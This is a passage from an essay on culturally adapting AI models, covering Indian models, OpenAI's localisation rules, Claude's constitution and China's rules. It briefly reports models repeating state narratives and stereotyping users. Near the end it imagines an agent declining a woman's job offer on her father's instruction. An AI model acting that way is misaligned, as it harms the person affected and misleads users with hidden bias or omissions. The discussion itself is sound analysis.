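Some companies and governments want their own models, partly for political reasons discussed in the next section. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models built for Indian users with six general ones. When the prompt named no country, all six Indian models were farther from India than the United States was on the map of values that Eren and colleagues used. On 94 questions on which Indians and Americans differ, three of the Indian models leaned towards American answers and the other three leaned neither way.

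Training for India sometimes even removed knowledge. Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, was made by further training a French model, Mistral 3.1. When Agarwal and colleagues named India and asked about etiquette there, Mistral answered 61% of the questions correctly and Sarvam-M only 35%. In one question, a dinner guest passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral answered that this was unacceptable, and Sarvam-M that it was acceptable.

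Agarwal and colleagues blame the training material, because several developers had machine-translated English examples into Hindi and added little written by Indians. That resembles the third row of Jinnai's table, where the judgements are foreign even though the language is local. The models were also small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, so a much larger one trained on Indian writing from the start might do better.

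A closer match would not always be an improvement, though. In the survey, 53% of Indians called military rule a somewhat or very good way to govern their country, while Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. To match the population, it would have to call military rule good more than half the time. Agarwal and colleagues count the difference as misalignment, but many developers would welcome it.

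Newer work suggests that the shortage goes beyond national models. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from ten public datasets by whether they had cultural content and which places it concerned. They found cultural content in 65% of the samples from a large collection of web text, the kind developers use in the first stage of training. The share was 12% in a dataset of instructions for post-training, 18% in a preference dataset, and under 1% in a dataset for training models to reason.

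Part of this drop comes from the method. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole web documents but only the user's side of the later material, and a long web page has more chances to mention a festival than a short question does. The later datasets also contain far more mathematics and code. But even within the humanities and arts, the share fell from 88% in the web text to 49% in the instructions.

The kind of cultural content matters too. Much of the cultural content was facts and names for things such as foods and holidays, with less about people's preferences or how they deal with one another. A model can learn the date of Diwali from this material more easily than it can learn how a family might argue about a daughter's job. India was the most common place in both the web text and the instructions, so a lack of text about India may not fully explain the Indian models' results.

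Sahu and colleagues tried two remedies on a small multilingual model. Training it further on just the cultural part of the instructions raised its score on etiquette questions by only 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 5. The second remedy kept all the instructions and labelled them by place, subject and kind of cultural content. Many labels were left out at random so that the model would also learn to work without them. Compared with the same training without labels, this raised the etiquette score by 8 points without harming mathematics, but lowered the score on a test of cultural facts by 1 point. The labels added no new cultural material, so they probably helped by making the existing material easier for the model to use.

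### Stereotypes and missing minorities

Adaptation can also produce an outsider's version of a culture. Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write short texts about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an e-mail asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote alone, and others got suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were for non-Indian ones, such as pizza and Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs.

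For another group, the researchers told Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian user. Its first suggestions were then all Indian, but it described them with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". The resulting essays were no closer to what Indians wrote alone than essays written with Sarvam-M's ordinary suggestions were. The instruction changed the subject matter but kept a foreigner's view of it, rather as Burton did with the *Arabian Nights*.

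The same habit could do more damage when an assistant gives advice. An assistant told only that the woman is Indian might bring up an arranged marriage or a strict father-in-law she never mentioned. She would then have to correct its assumptions about her life before she could get any help.

A developer that measures only how much a model adapts could easily reward poor adaptations. In *Translating Across Cultures*, Singh, Patidar and Vig (2024) had models rewrite dialogues from the American sitcom *Friends* for an Indian audience, and drew on skopos theory to explain why a translator might change customs as well as words. They measured the share of American references that a model changed. Because this doesn't show whether the changes were good, they also scored each dialogue for naturalness, offensiveness and stereotyped behaviour.

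The loss of minority views is harder to notice, because many of the standard measures can't detect it. Tao and colleagues and Eren and colleagues represent each country by a single average point, so a model can score perfectly without reflecting any of the disagreement inside the country. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model by a broad category hides the differences among the people in it. Narrower categories, such as religion and age as well as country, may reduce the problem, but they also give the model more to base stereotypes on. In the 60% example, the daughters who most need an outside opinion may well belong to the other 40%, and an assistant adapted to the national average would repeat what they have already heard at home.

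### From survey answers to advice

Cultural prompting is most promising for background knowledge, where it can correct obvious mistakes. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* that models often answered non-English questions with holidays and songs from English-speaking countries, and that prompts mentioning culture reduced this considerably. But Agarwal and colleagues found that such prompts slightly lowered their models' scores on questions about Indian and American customs.

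Moral weight is harder to test, and there is little evidence that survey results carry over to it. Tao and colleagues caution against assuming that a model's survey answers predict how it behaves in ordinary use, and Eren and colleagues make the same point about open-ended conversation. In the offensiveness test, the standard version of Llama did slightly worse after training on the survey alone than with no cultural training. When Pourdavood named a country in requests for advice, Claude's position did not change, although naming a country greatly changes many models' survey answers.

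The difference between the two kinds of prompt may explain the last result. Tao and colleagues told the model to be an average person from Jordan, while Pourdavood's imaginary users only said where they were writing from. A model's ability to play an average Jordanian shows that it has learned something about Jordan, but it doesn't follow that the model should answer as a Jordanian when somebody asks for help.

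A better test would therefore use the woman's request instead of a questionnaire, and have people from her country rate the replies with and without the adaptation. Researchers would need to report the ratings separately for daughters who share the majority's view and daughters who don't, because the average rating could go up if the adapted replies pleased the 60% in the majority, even if they failed everyone else.

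## Who decides what a model may adapt, and where are the limits?

An adaptation can work as intended even if nobody should have asked for it. If a ministry wanted an assistant that told daughters to obey their parents, a developer could probably train one. The companies that build the models currently decide which such requests to accept, within the laws of the countries where they do business. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their limits, and China has written its own into law.

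### What OpenAI allows a local version to change

OpenAI published its localisation policy on 6 February 2026. Its starting point is that few countries can build a leading model, so most will have to adapt someone else's. Governments had told OpenAI that they wanted to build "sovereign AI" with the company, and that translation alone was not enough.

Under the rule mentioned earlier, a local version may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. The rule comes with a duty to tell users about changes. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must state in the reply what type of information is missing and why, though it need not reveal the information. It must also identify anything added.

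The policy summarises rules from the *Model Spec*, in which OpenAI (2025) set out the commitments in more detail. The two documents differ in places:

| | Localisation policy, February 2026 | *Model Spec*, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What localisation cannot override | The Spec's "binding rules" | Every principle above the lowest level, "guideline" |
| Exception for local law | Absent from this rule, though the policy expects some legally required omissions | Written into the rule |
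| Products covered | Those that OpenAI offers directly to consumers | The same. OpenAI encourages businesses and organisations with their own subscriptions to follow the rules, but doesn't require it |
| What users learn about changes | A notice in each affected reply | "Further transparency" about significant changes, including those due to local law |

The exception for local law covers both Germany's ban on Holocaust denial and other countries' bans on criticising the ruler, because it does not depend on who made a law or whom it protects. OpenAI can still refuse to operate in a country, but the Spec gives no test for when it should. The policy also leaves open what happens if a government forbids the notice as well as the information.

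Under one section of the Spec, the model should never avoid a topic just because it is controversial. If a user asks about Tiananmen Square, for example, a good answer describes the protests and massacre of 1989 and adds that China censors discussion of them, while a bad one changes the subject to the square's monuments. Because this section is only a guideline, on a literal reading a local version could override it even if no law required the change.

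In practice the gap is probably narrower. The objectivity rule ranks higher, and for ChatGPT it forbids outside customisation that introduces omissions which could undermine people's ability to form their own opinions. It is hard to believe that leaving out any mention of the massacre would not affect the balance of facts. Still, OpenAI could close the gap by moving the Tiananmen rule up a level.

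Some limits apply to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI says it will not let anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. These limits would forbid a government from using a model to track dissidents, but it is less clear whether they cover a model that merely describes the government's record in a flattering way.

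OpenAI has revised the Spec since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to localisation in the August 2026 version, though they mention a few unspecified small changes. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it with the older text and finds no change to the red-line principles, which include the localisation rule. OpenAI's summaries of the two revisions don't mention the rule on moral questions or its examples, so the next part takes both from the October 2025 text.

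### Neutral answers and their exceptions

When someone asks a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI wants the model to describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. But if the question is about a fundamental violation of human rights, such as genocide or slavery, OpenAI wants it to say plainly that the violation is wrong.

Hardly anyone will object to those two examples, so they give little guidance on harder cases. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave their own country. A law that stopped the woman with the job offer from leaving would violate that right, but her mother crying about it would not. Her father hiding her passport would be closer to a violation, and the Spec does not make clear whether the model should then drop its neutrality. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many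 of the examples added in 2026 have such obvious answers that they fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

The Spec's most direct example of cultural respect concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A user asks what a jirga is and whether people still use them. The approved answer explains that people value jirgas for locally trusted decisions, especially where courts are hard to reach. It mentions that some rulings have been criticized for conflicting with national law or human rights standards, but ends by saying that jirgas still matter a great deal to many communities. The rejected answer, which OpenAI calls judgmental, says that modern courts should probably replace jirgas.

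The approved answer resembles a thick translation because it explains why people use the jirga. But it doesn't say who the critics are, and a reader could easily assume they are foreign lawyers. Jirgas have traditionally been all-male, and some have settled feuds by giving a girl in marriage to the other family. Afghan and Pakistani women have campaigned against this practice. An answer that presents the jirga as local and human rights as foreign leaves out these women.

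A model can combine OpenAI's two rules when a user asks whether a jirga may give a girl away to end a feud. It can explain why elders might want to stop the killing and still say that forcing her to marry is wrong. Calling this one practice wrong doesn't require the model to recommend abolishing jirgas.

Another example is more relevant to the job offer. A user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend because she is unsure of her feelings for him. The approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you", and OpenAI praises it for supporting the user's autonomy in a big decision. The example is in a section on people's ties to the real world. That section has the highest rank in the Spec, so no local version could override it.

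The woman's parents might hear that sentence as taking a side in the argument. OpenAI seems to have meant only that the assistant should not make the decision for her. An assistant could respect this by saying that the choice belongs to her and her family, or by asking her whose choice she thinks it is. But a model trained on many replies that begin "Only you can decide" may still learn that such choices belong to the individual alone.

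The October 2026 revision could lead a model to adapt either more or less to a user's culture. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should follow relevant social norms but keep objectivity as a strong default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. So if the woman writes in Korean, the model should not take this as a request for the advice most Koreans would give. It may still have to decide which social norms are relevant to her, and people in her family may disagree about that.

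Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the revision that warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may raise something they have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual choice as their decision. This protects well against both a model that assumes every daughter secretly wants to leave and one that assumes every Korean daughter wants to stay.

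In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the new Spec and has asked the public which parts they disagree with.

### A school curriculum and a royal family

The pilot for Estonian students, which follows the local curriculum and approaches to teaching, seems like the easy case because the curriculum is a public document and voters can replace the government responsible for it.

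Every curriculum chooses which facts pupils should learn and how much time each deserves. Suppose a student from Estonia's large Russian-speaking minority asks a model about 1940, when the Soviet Union annexed the country. The Estonian curriculum will rightly call this an occupation, but the student may have heard something different from a grandparent. A local version of the model could keep the facts as they are and help the student understand why the grandparent sees them differently. If it dropped the subject because it wasn't in that year's syllabus, it would change the balance of facts.

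The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI provides to educational institutions, so it seems to count as an organisation's subscription rather than a direct consumer product. OpenAI only encourages the administrators of such subscriptions to follow its rules on localisation and transparency. OpenAI may well be applying the stricter rules in Estonia anyway, but the Spec doesn't require the schools to accept them.

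The same distinction matters much more in the United Arab Emirates. On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported that the company was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). People familiar with the plan said this version would suit the local language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. OpenAI officials told Semafor that it was for the country's government.

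One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would present a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This account doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed, and the details were still under discussion at the time.

Albergotti also reported that the ordinary version of ChatGPT would remain available in the Emirates, with notices where local law prohibited some content. In his hypothetical example, a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content might be told that the request violates the law. Such a notice would be more honest than a vague refusal, but it could overstate the law. Asking a question is not promotion, and a company that wants to avoid trouble may apply a ban more widely than a court would.

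It is unclear what has happened to the government version. OpenAI's model release notes from March to November 2026, collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mention the Emirates only in connection with "inference residency", meaning where the computers that run a model are located. A contract to run models in Abu Dhabi does not show that anyone has changed the models' political answers. The notes also do not show that the project has ended, since OpenAI might not publicly announce a version for one government.

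If the version exists, OpenAI's published rules might not forbid it from taking a political line. The ban on changing the balance of facts covers consumer products, and a tool for civil servants isn't one. There is a reasonable case for this exception. A ministry is entitled to have an assistant draft letters that reflect its policy, just as a press officer does, and the officials who read the drafts know that they reflect their employer's policy.

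The case is much weaker if the ministry puts the same assistant on a public website. The government would still be the client, in translators' terms, but the readers would now be people who may want to know whether it is telling them the truth. An Emirati who asks about political prisoners on a public service site is in roughly the same position as the woman who gets career advice from a recruitment agency's assistant. Nord's principle of loyalty would require the assistant at least to make clear whose case it is presenting.

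Financial connections complicate this further. G42's chairman is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. Albergotti notes that MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and that Abu Dhabi could be crucial to OpenAI's effort to raise another $50 billion. None of this shows that investors influenced the model. OpenAI ranks instructions from the company, businesses and users, and gives governments no rank of their own. But a government can still affect a model by passing a law, becoming a customer or controlling money the developer needs, and the Spec deals openly with only the first two.

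### Claude's constitution and the objection that it is Western

Anthropic relies on character more than on rules. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's October revision widened this contrast by removing some of the passages about qualities such as kindness.

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be a presence that people from many traditions, religions and worldviews would have reason to welcome. This doesn't mean being bland or pleasing everyone. Anthropic also wants Claude to help people on their own terms, take seriously those who would object to what it does, and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. On divisive political questions, Claude should by default act somewhat like a mediator or civil servant and not volunteer its own opinions.

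In Claude's constitution, Anthropic doesn't claim to know which moral tradition is right. Where traditions disagree, it wants Claude to lean towards the parts of them that stress cooperation, compromise and fair terms for living together. It also wants Claude to keep to norms that most people share, such as opposition to torture, exploitation and abuse, even if a clever argument seems to justify breaking them.

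One objection is that this pluralism rests on a Western idea of the person. The user has a say over matters within her own purview, while Claude only considers the interests of other people affected. The parents in the job-abroad case may believe they are entitled to a say in the decision too. Even compromise and fair terms between different groups are values that liberal philosophers have done much to promote.

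Pourdavood's study gives the objection some support. It found that Claude's survey answers were closest to those of Germans, New Zealanders and the Dutch. But he tested Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, months before it published the current constitution, so his results can't show that constitution's effects. They may reflect earlier principles, the training data or the preferences of the people who rated answers.

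The text is more open than the objection implies. Anthropic asks Claude to honour existing institutions and ways of life, and an adviser could cite this to defend the parents' claim to a share in the decision. The ideal of living peacefully with people who disagree is also not only Western. Muslim, Hindu and Confucian societies have long lived with religious difference, each in its own way and not always kindly.

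The constitution supports more than one answer to the woman. "A presence that people would have reason to welcome" could mean one that her parents would accept, or one that would have helped her mother leave home thirty years ago. Both readings belong to the same tradition. A more detailed rule would reduce this uncertainty, but Anthropic would then be choosing in advance between mother and daughter.

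### Values as a condition of doing business in China

In China, the government sets these limits. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the mainland public to uphold the "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article also requires companies to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief and sex, a requirement that would be familiar to developers in other countries.

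The core socialist values are twelve terms that the Chinese Communist Party adopted in 2012. They include democracy, freedom, equality and justice, which an American company could also endorse, but in China the Party decides what they mean. A developer in California could therefore sincerely promise to respect these values and still fail an inspection because it understood the terms differently.

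A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 specifies how to test whether a model complies with the law. A company must keep at least 2,000 questions for checking its model's answers, and at least 90% of the answers sampled must be acceptable. It must also keep two sets of at least 500 questions each for checking refusals. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture.

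Because of the limit on refusals, a model that declined every question about Chinese politics would fail. The company has to train its model to answer some of these questions acceptably. Users then get answers that look complete, whereas a refusal would have shown them that something was missing.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The center ran downloaded copies on its own computers, so a filter on DeepSeek's website can't explain the result. An American agency isn't a neutral judge of a Chinese rival, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the law from the effect of training on censored text. Still, the result suggests that a model can carry one government's political limits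 to users in other countries, who never agreed to them.

No model could satisfy both China's rules and OpenAI's Tiananmen example. In the answer OpenAI approves, the model mentions that newspapers and textbooks in China exclude the events and that many younger people there don't know about them. A student in Beijing who doesn't know about the events needs this information most and is least likely to notice if an answer leaves it out.

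### National choice and the people it leaves out

None of this makes national control unreasonable. Voters in Seoul or Nairobi didn't elect the executives of a company in San Francisco and can't vote them out. OpenAI compares AI to electricity, and few countries would let a foreign supplier alone set the rules for their power grid. If the AI company's idea of a neutral answer is closer to Dutch opinion than to Kenyan opinion, refusing every government's request also imposes a view on Kenyans.

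Some national rules also protect people whom a global default would neglect. A government might require an assistant to work in a minority language, know which local clinics are free, or follow stricter rules on children's data. Germany's law against Holocaust denial restricts speech, but it came out of the country's history, and German courts can review it. A developer that treated every local restriction as censorship would, in this case, be substituting American law for German law.

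The argument for national choice is much weaker when a government wants to control criticism of itself. The government is then a party to the dispute, so its claim to represent the culture deserves the scepticism we would give a company that graded its own safety record. ASEAN's governments, as described earlier, adopted a European idea about security after the parts about how they treated their citizens had been removed. A government often doesn't consult the people who need an outside account of its conduct.

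Adapting a model to a country can put minorities at risk as well as dissidents. A national version might describe marriage according to the majority's religion, or call a minority's language a dialect. Most users might like these changes, and an elected parliament might request them, so a developer can't avoid the problem by accepting requests only from democracies. An elected government's authority to make laws doesn't extend to deciding what minorities believe about their families.

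It matters whether people can choose another assistant. If the Emirates get a government version of ChatGPT and residents keep the ordinary one, people who distrust the government version can use the ordinary one, although its answers will still be subject to local law. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and companies that serve the public there must follow the official rules. Albergotti expects governments to find models harder to control than social media, partly because people can remove restrictions from a model or run an unrestricted one on their own devices. That will help people with some technical knowledge more than those whose only assistant is at a school or government office.

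A developer may also have to choose between offering a restricted service and offering none. If it refuses to adapt its model, people may lose help with medical questions, job applications and homework, and the government may buy a model from a less scrupulous developer. These risks are a serious argument for adapting when the restriction is narrow and users can see it. The argument is much weaker when the government wants the model to promote official views secretly, because wider use then does more harm.

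### Who can speak for a culture

Governments are the easiest representatives for a company to find because they have offices, budgets and officials who can sign a contract. But a state and a culture seldom have the same boundaries. Roughly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, many of them from South Asia, and a model tuned to Emirati Arabic and the monarchy's outlook would not represent them. Korean culture includes people under two governments hostile to each other and millions more abroad. OpenAI's policy refers to cultural norms and values but doesn't specify whether a user's location, language or nationality determines which norms apply.

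Community leaders may know more about customs than a ministry does, but they often have an interest in how outsiders understand those customs. A developer preparing a model for Hong Kong's New Territories in 1993 would naturally have consulted the men who officially represented the villages, and they would have said that daughters do not inherit land. The women who sang new words to the old laments came from the same villages and knew the customs just as well, but a developer working from a list of official bodies would not have found them.

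Surveys have the considerable advantage of including people who hold no office. But as the survey of patients in Los Angeles showed, even a large majority's view is a poor guide to what the next person who asks will think. Surveys are also less informative where people are afraid to answer honestly, or where a government has controlled what they could read. If a developer matches its model to the opinions of people who have never heard of the Tiananmen massacre, the model will partly reflect the government's censorship.

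Scholars, religious teachers and local reviewers can correct mistakes, and a developer should want several who disagree. Their role is easier to justify when they explain what a custom means to the people who follow it than when they judge what others should do. An expert on Confucian ethics can tell a developer why a nightly video call might not satisfy the woman's parents, but the expert has no more right than she does to decide whether the call should be enough.

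Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider whether people gained power through a fair process, whether anyone can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. These questions are about political power in general, but a developer could also ask them about a request to adapt a model. Estonia's curriculum would do fairly well on all three. A confidential instruction to repeat a royal family's political line would do badly, even if most Emiratis admired the family.

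Much of this is for the woman herself to decide. Her government can determine what visa she needs, and an honest survey could show what her neighbours think about daughters who leave. If she tells the assistant she wants advice consistent with her parents' faith, that is a better reason to adapt than any ministry could give. If she says she is tired of hearing what people like her are supposed to do, the assistant has no reason to defer to a ministry, a survey or a panel of experts instead of her.

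## Where does the comparison with translation fail?

Most of the lessons so far come from people who carried an existing text, product or norm from one group to another. An AI model that gives advice is doing a different task. Because of the differences, some lessons no longer apply, and others still hold but require developers to act on them differently.

### No original to be faithful to

If a translator of Paul's letters gets the Greek wrong, a critic can prove it by checking the original. Critics who call a translation too free or too literal are also comparing it with the original. But when the woman with the job offer asks her assistant whether she should go, no earlier text contains the correct answer, so critics have no obvious original to compare the reply with.

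Translators don't always have a settled original either. New Testament manuscripts differ, so someone has to decide which Greek text to translate, and Vermeer treated any source text as only an offer of information. But even a disputed original rules out many translations, whereas a developer has to choose something else to limit how a model's values can be adapted.

The simplest choice is the answer the model would give in its main language. Researchers already test medical models this way. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found that most multilingual tests translate the questions from one language and keep the original answers as correct. Two of the tests use a Spanish licensing exam for doctors, and their makers kept the Spanish doctors' answers for every language without consulting doctors elsewhere.

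That is reasonable for a question about how a drug works, but not for advice that depends on where someone lives. Bui and colleagues describe a chatbot that gives Indian women information about sexual and reproductive health. Its dietary advice suited India but lost marks on a widely used test because it did not match a list of fish for the American market. The American list was no more an original than the Indian advice. The assistant's English reply to the woman, which served earlier as a source text, is not an original either, because it starts from her own wishes and so is already adapted to some readers.

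Professionals disagree about what should stay constant. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States on whether a model should answer medical questions the same way in every language. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Bui and colleagues found no study showing which approach helps patients more.

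A behaviour specification is a better candidate because it has authors who can explain what they meant. But a reply is more like a judgment made under a law than a translation of a novel. Two judges can apply the same law and reach different results without either misreading it. Similarly, Claude's constitution rules out some replies to the woman, such as one that hides a contract term, but supports more than one answer.

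The training text is a worse candidate, because it contains the daughter's side, the parents' side and much in between. People also often disagree about what is in it. When Sahu and colleagues had three people label samples by type of cultural content, their agreement ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Training text also reflects whoever controls what people may publish. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found news scripted by the Chinese state in training datasets. Further training an open-weight model on such material made its answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable. The study also found that models were more pro-government in the languages of countries with less press freedom, a pattern that covered 37 countries according to UC San Diego's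 *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. This second finding is only a correlation, but a model faithful to text like this would partly reflect what a censor wanted published.

A moral principle comes closest to a source text, because a developer can check whether it is preserved across languages, for instance by testing whether the assistant treats the woman's decision as hers in each one. But a translator of Homer doesn't have to show that Homer was right, whereas a developer that applies a principle in forty languages has to defend it to people who reject it. Translation theory doesn't provide arguments for that defense.

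Because an assistant's reply has no source text, the old dispute over how far a translation may depart from its original applies less well. A reply can still sound local or foreign, but neither quality shows that it is faithful. Nord's principle of loyalty applies much better because it concerns duties to people, and an assistant still has a developer, a client and a user.

### Who stands behind the words

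In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman argued that the word "speaker" covers three roles. The animator voices the words, the author selects the sentiments and wording, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. One person often fills all three roles, but the essay *Participation* (2004) gives the example of a press secretary who voices what a speech writer composed, while the head of state is responsible for it.

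Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. A modern translator chooses every English word of that argument without defending slavery, because the view is still Aristotle's. But if a careers adviser tells a woman that daughters belong at home, she can hold the adviser responsible for that view, wherever the adviser picked it up.

An assistant moves between these positions, sometimes within one conversation. *Chatting with Bots* (2024), a philosophy paper on whether chatbots make assertions, points out that false statements worry us less when someone has asked for a short story than when the chatbot presents them as fact. The woman's requests might divide up as follows:

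| Her request | Who composes the reply | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a letter from her father | Her father chose the content and the model chooses the new wording | Her father |
| Draft an e-mail to her parents | Mostly the model | The woman, once she sends it |
| Explain how a strict Confucian would see her case | The model | The strict Confucian for the opinion, the developer for the accuracy of the account |
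| Advise her whether to go | The model | The developer, or the business that offers the assistant |

The last entry is open to dispute, but a model can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so somebody else has to answer for its advice. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for giving a passenger wrong information about fares. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. But that case concerned a factual error, and it is much less clear what a company would owe someone for bad moral advice.

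A developer might reply that an assistant can report opinions without adopting them, as the thick reply to the woman did with "many families near you". Goffman described how speakers routinely embed other people's words in their own, and an assistant can do this honestly when it reports a real disagreement and says whose opinions they are. But Goffman also noticed that a speaker who quotes a proverb brings in an anonymous authority. An assistant that answers the woman with a proverb about grateful children is still advising her to stay, while seeming only to repeat what everyone knows.

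Translators' habits therefore remain a good guide when the assistant translates, drafts or explains, but a poor one when it gives advice, because a developer can't excuse bad advice by saying it came from the user's culture.

### When nobody can compare versions

Readers of Phillips's New Testament knew it was a translation and could find the kiss in an older Bible, but the woman sees only one reply and has no reason to think the assistant might have written a different one.

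Many readers of translations are not much better off. The owner of House's washing machine doesn't know that the instructions are a translation, and few people who buy a translated novel could read the original. But a few experts can, and they protect other readers by checking the translator's work. Jerome's enemies compared his Latin with the Greek, and Bible Research showed that Nida had misused Arnold. Such checking depends on a fixed text that everyone shares. The assistant writes its reply for the woman alone, so no critic is likely to see it.

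Unlike a reader of Phillips, she can get a second version within a minute by asking again in English or asking what the assistant would have told a Swede. But two replies can differ by chance, as The Argument's test showed, and she won't try this unless she already suspects something.

This makes disclosure more important and changes where it belongs. Nord could justify her choices in one preface because all her readers had the same book. A developer has to put the explanation in the reply, as OpenAI promises to do for omissions that the law requires. Outsiders also have to do the critic's job by testing the model on many questions.

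### Asking instead of guessing

Phillips had to choose between the kiss and the handshake for all his readers. An assistant can ask the woman who she thinks should decide about the move, as a doctor can ask a patient, and it can change its approach if she objects. Interpreters have always been able to do this, so in this respect an assistant is closer to an interpreter than to a printed translation.

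Asking has its own difficulties. The question "Your decision or your family's?" leaves out a woman who thinks the decision depends on her husband, or on what God wants. She may not know what she thinks, which could be why she wrote. An agent that works for hours without supervision also can't keep stopping to ask.

The assistant also has to use what it learns. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports that models can fail to do this, so a model might work out that the woman is Korean and then answer as if it didn't know. One test used expressions that people interpret differently, such as whether 6 p.m. is afternoon or evening. The more clues models had about the user's culture, the more their interpretations differed between cultures. When told to consider the user's background, stronger models sometimes reasoned explicitly about what the time would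 mean to someone from that country. A developer should check both that the assistant asks the woman a question and that its advice changes after she answers.

Being able to ask users what they want mostly helps the developer. Schleiermacher's choice between moving the reader toward the writer and moving the writer toward the reader is much less stark when the reader can say how far she wants to move.

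### What language and country do not show

Localisers rely on language and country, and both are poor guides to someone's values. Bui and colleagues point out that a medical question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Developers use language because every message has one, and few describe the sender's background. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compared models with people in the United States, Mexico and Chile, warns that a Spanish-language service may suit Latin Americans' ways of expressing emotion even less well than an English one.

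A shared language can also carry one country's politics into another. Taiwan and mainland China both write Chinese, but Taiwan uses traditional characters. In Newtalk's news report *讓AI讀書算犯法？* (2026), the artist Wu Che-yu says these make up less than 1% of the Chinese text in leading models' training data. Wu wants models that neither use mainland terms for a video link nor answer "Xi Jinping" when a Taiwanese user asks who the head of state is. He started Taiwan.md, a collection of 1,123 articles intended mainly for models to read, but fear of breaking copyright law has slowed its growth. CNA's *日經亞洲：台灣發展本土生成式AI 對抗中國內容影響* (2026) reports that Taiwan is also speeding up work on its own models to counter the influence of mainland content.

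The concern extends beyond vocabulary to political content. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A Chinese speaker in Singapore or Vancouver may get those answers too. But even making a model specifically for Taiwan would require guesses about its users, who include Indigenous people, migrants from Vietnam and Indonesia, and people who disagree bitterly about relations with the mainland.

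Country is not a much better guide to a person's values. *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?* cites a re-analysis of Hofstede's own data in which differences between countries explained only a small percentage of the variation in individuals' values. Vas Taras, who led another study of the question, said in Quartz's *Why you shouldn’t identify your colleagues with their home country* that he could predict people's cultural values fairly accurately from their income, but would probably get them wrong from their nationality. Income still isn't a good basis for advice, because few people would want an assistant to decide how much they owe their parents from their salary.

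Models may make the problem worse, since *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) notes that they often stereotype users by country. Such stereotypes can be badly wrong for migrants. Suppose the woman comes from Kazakhstan's Korean minority, writes in Russian and lives in Germany. Her ancestry, language and address point to three different cultures, and none of them shows what she thinks a daughter owes her parents.

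Localisers can rely on these clues because grammar and honorifics depend on language, and visa rules depend on country. An assistant can safely use the same clues for grammar, manners and law. But the weight of a moral consideration doesn't closely follow language or country, so the industry's methods give a developer little basis for deciding how much the parents' wishes should count.

### Acts that affect other people

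A translation usually gives people something to read. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks such as sending messages and making payments, can change someone's situation directly. Suppose the woman's father tells an agent that in his family the father decides, and asks it to write to the foreign employer and decline the offer for her. An agent that adapted fully to its user's culture might do so. She would lose the job, and the employer would think she had turned it down.

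Translations have sometimes affected people just as directly. In 1840 the missionary Henry Williams translated the Treaty of Waitangi, between the British Crown and Māori chiefs, into Māori. The English text gave the Crown "sovereignty", but Williams used *kāwanatanga*, which is closer to "governance". Of the chiefs who signed, most signed the Māori text. New Zealanders still argue about what the chiefs agreed to. The Croatian *Astérix* could also have harmed Serbs who never read it.

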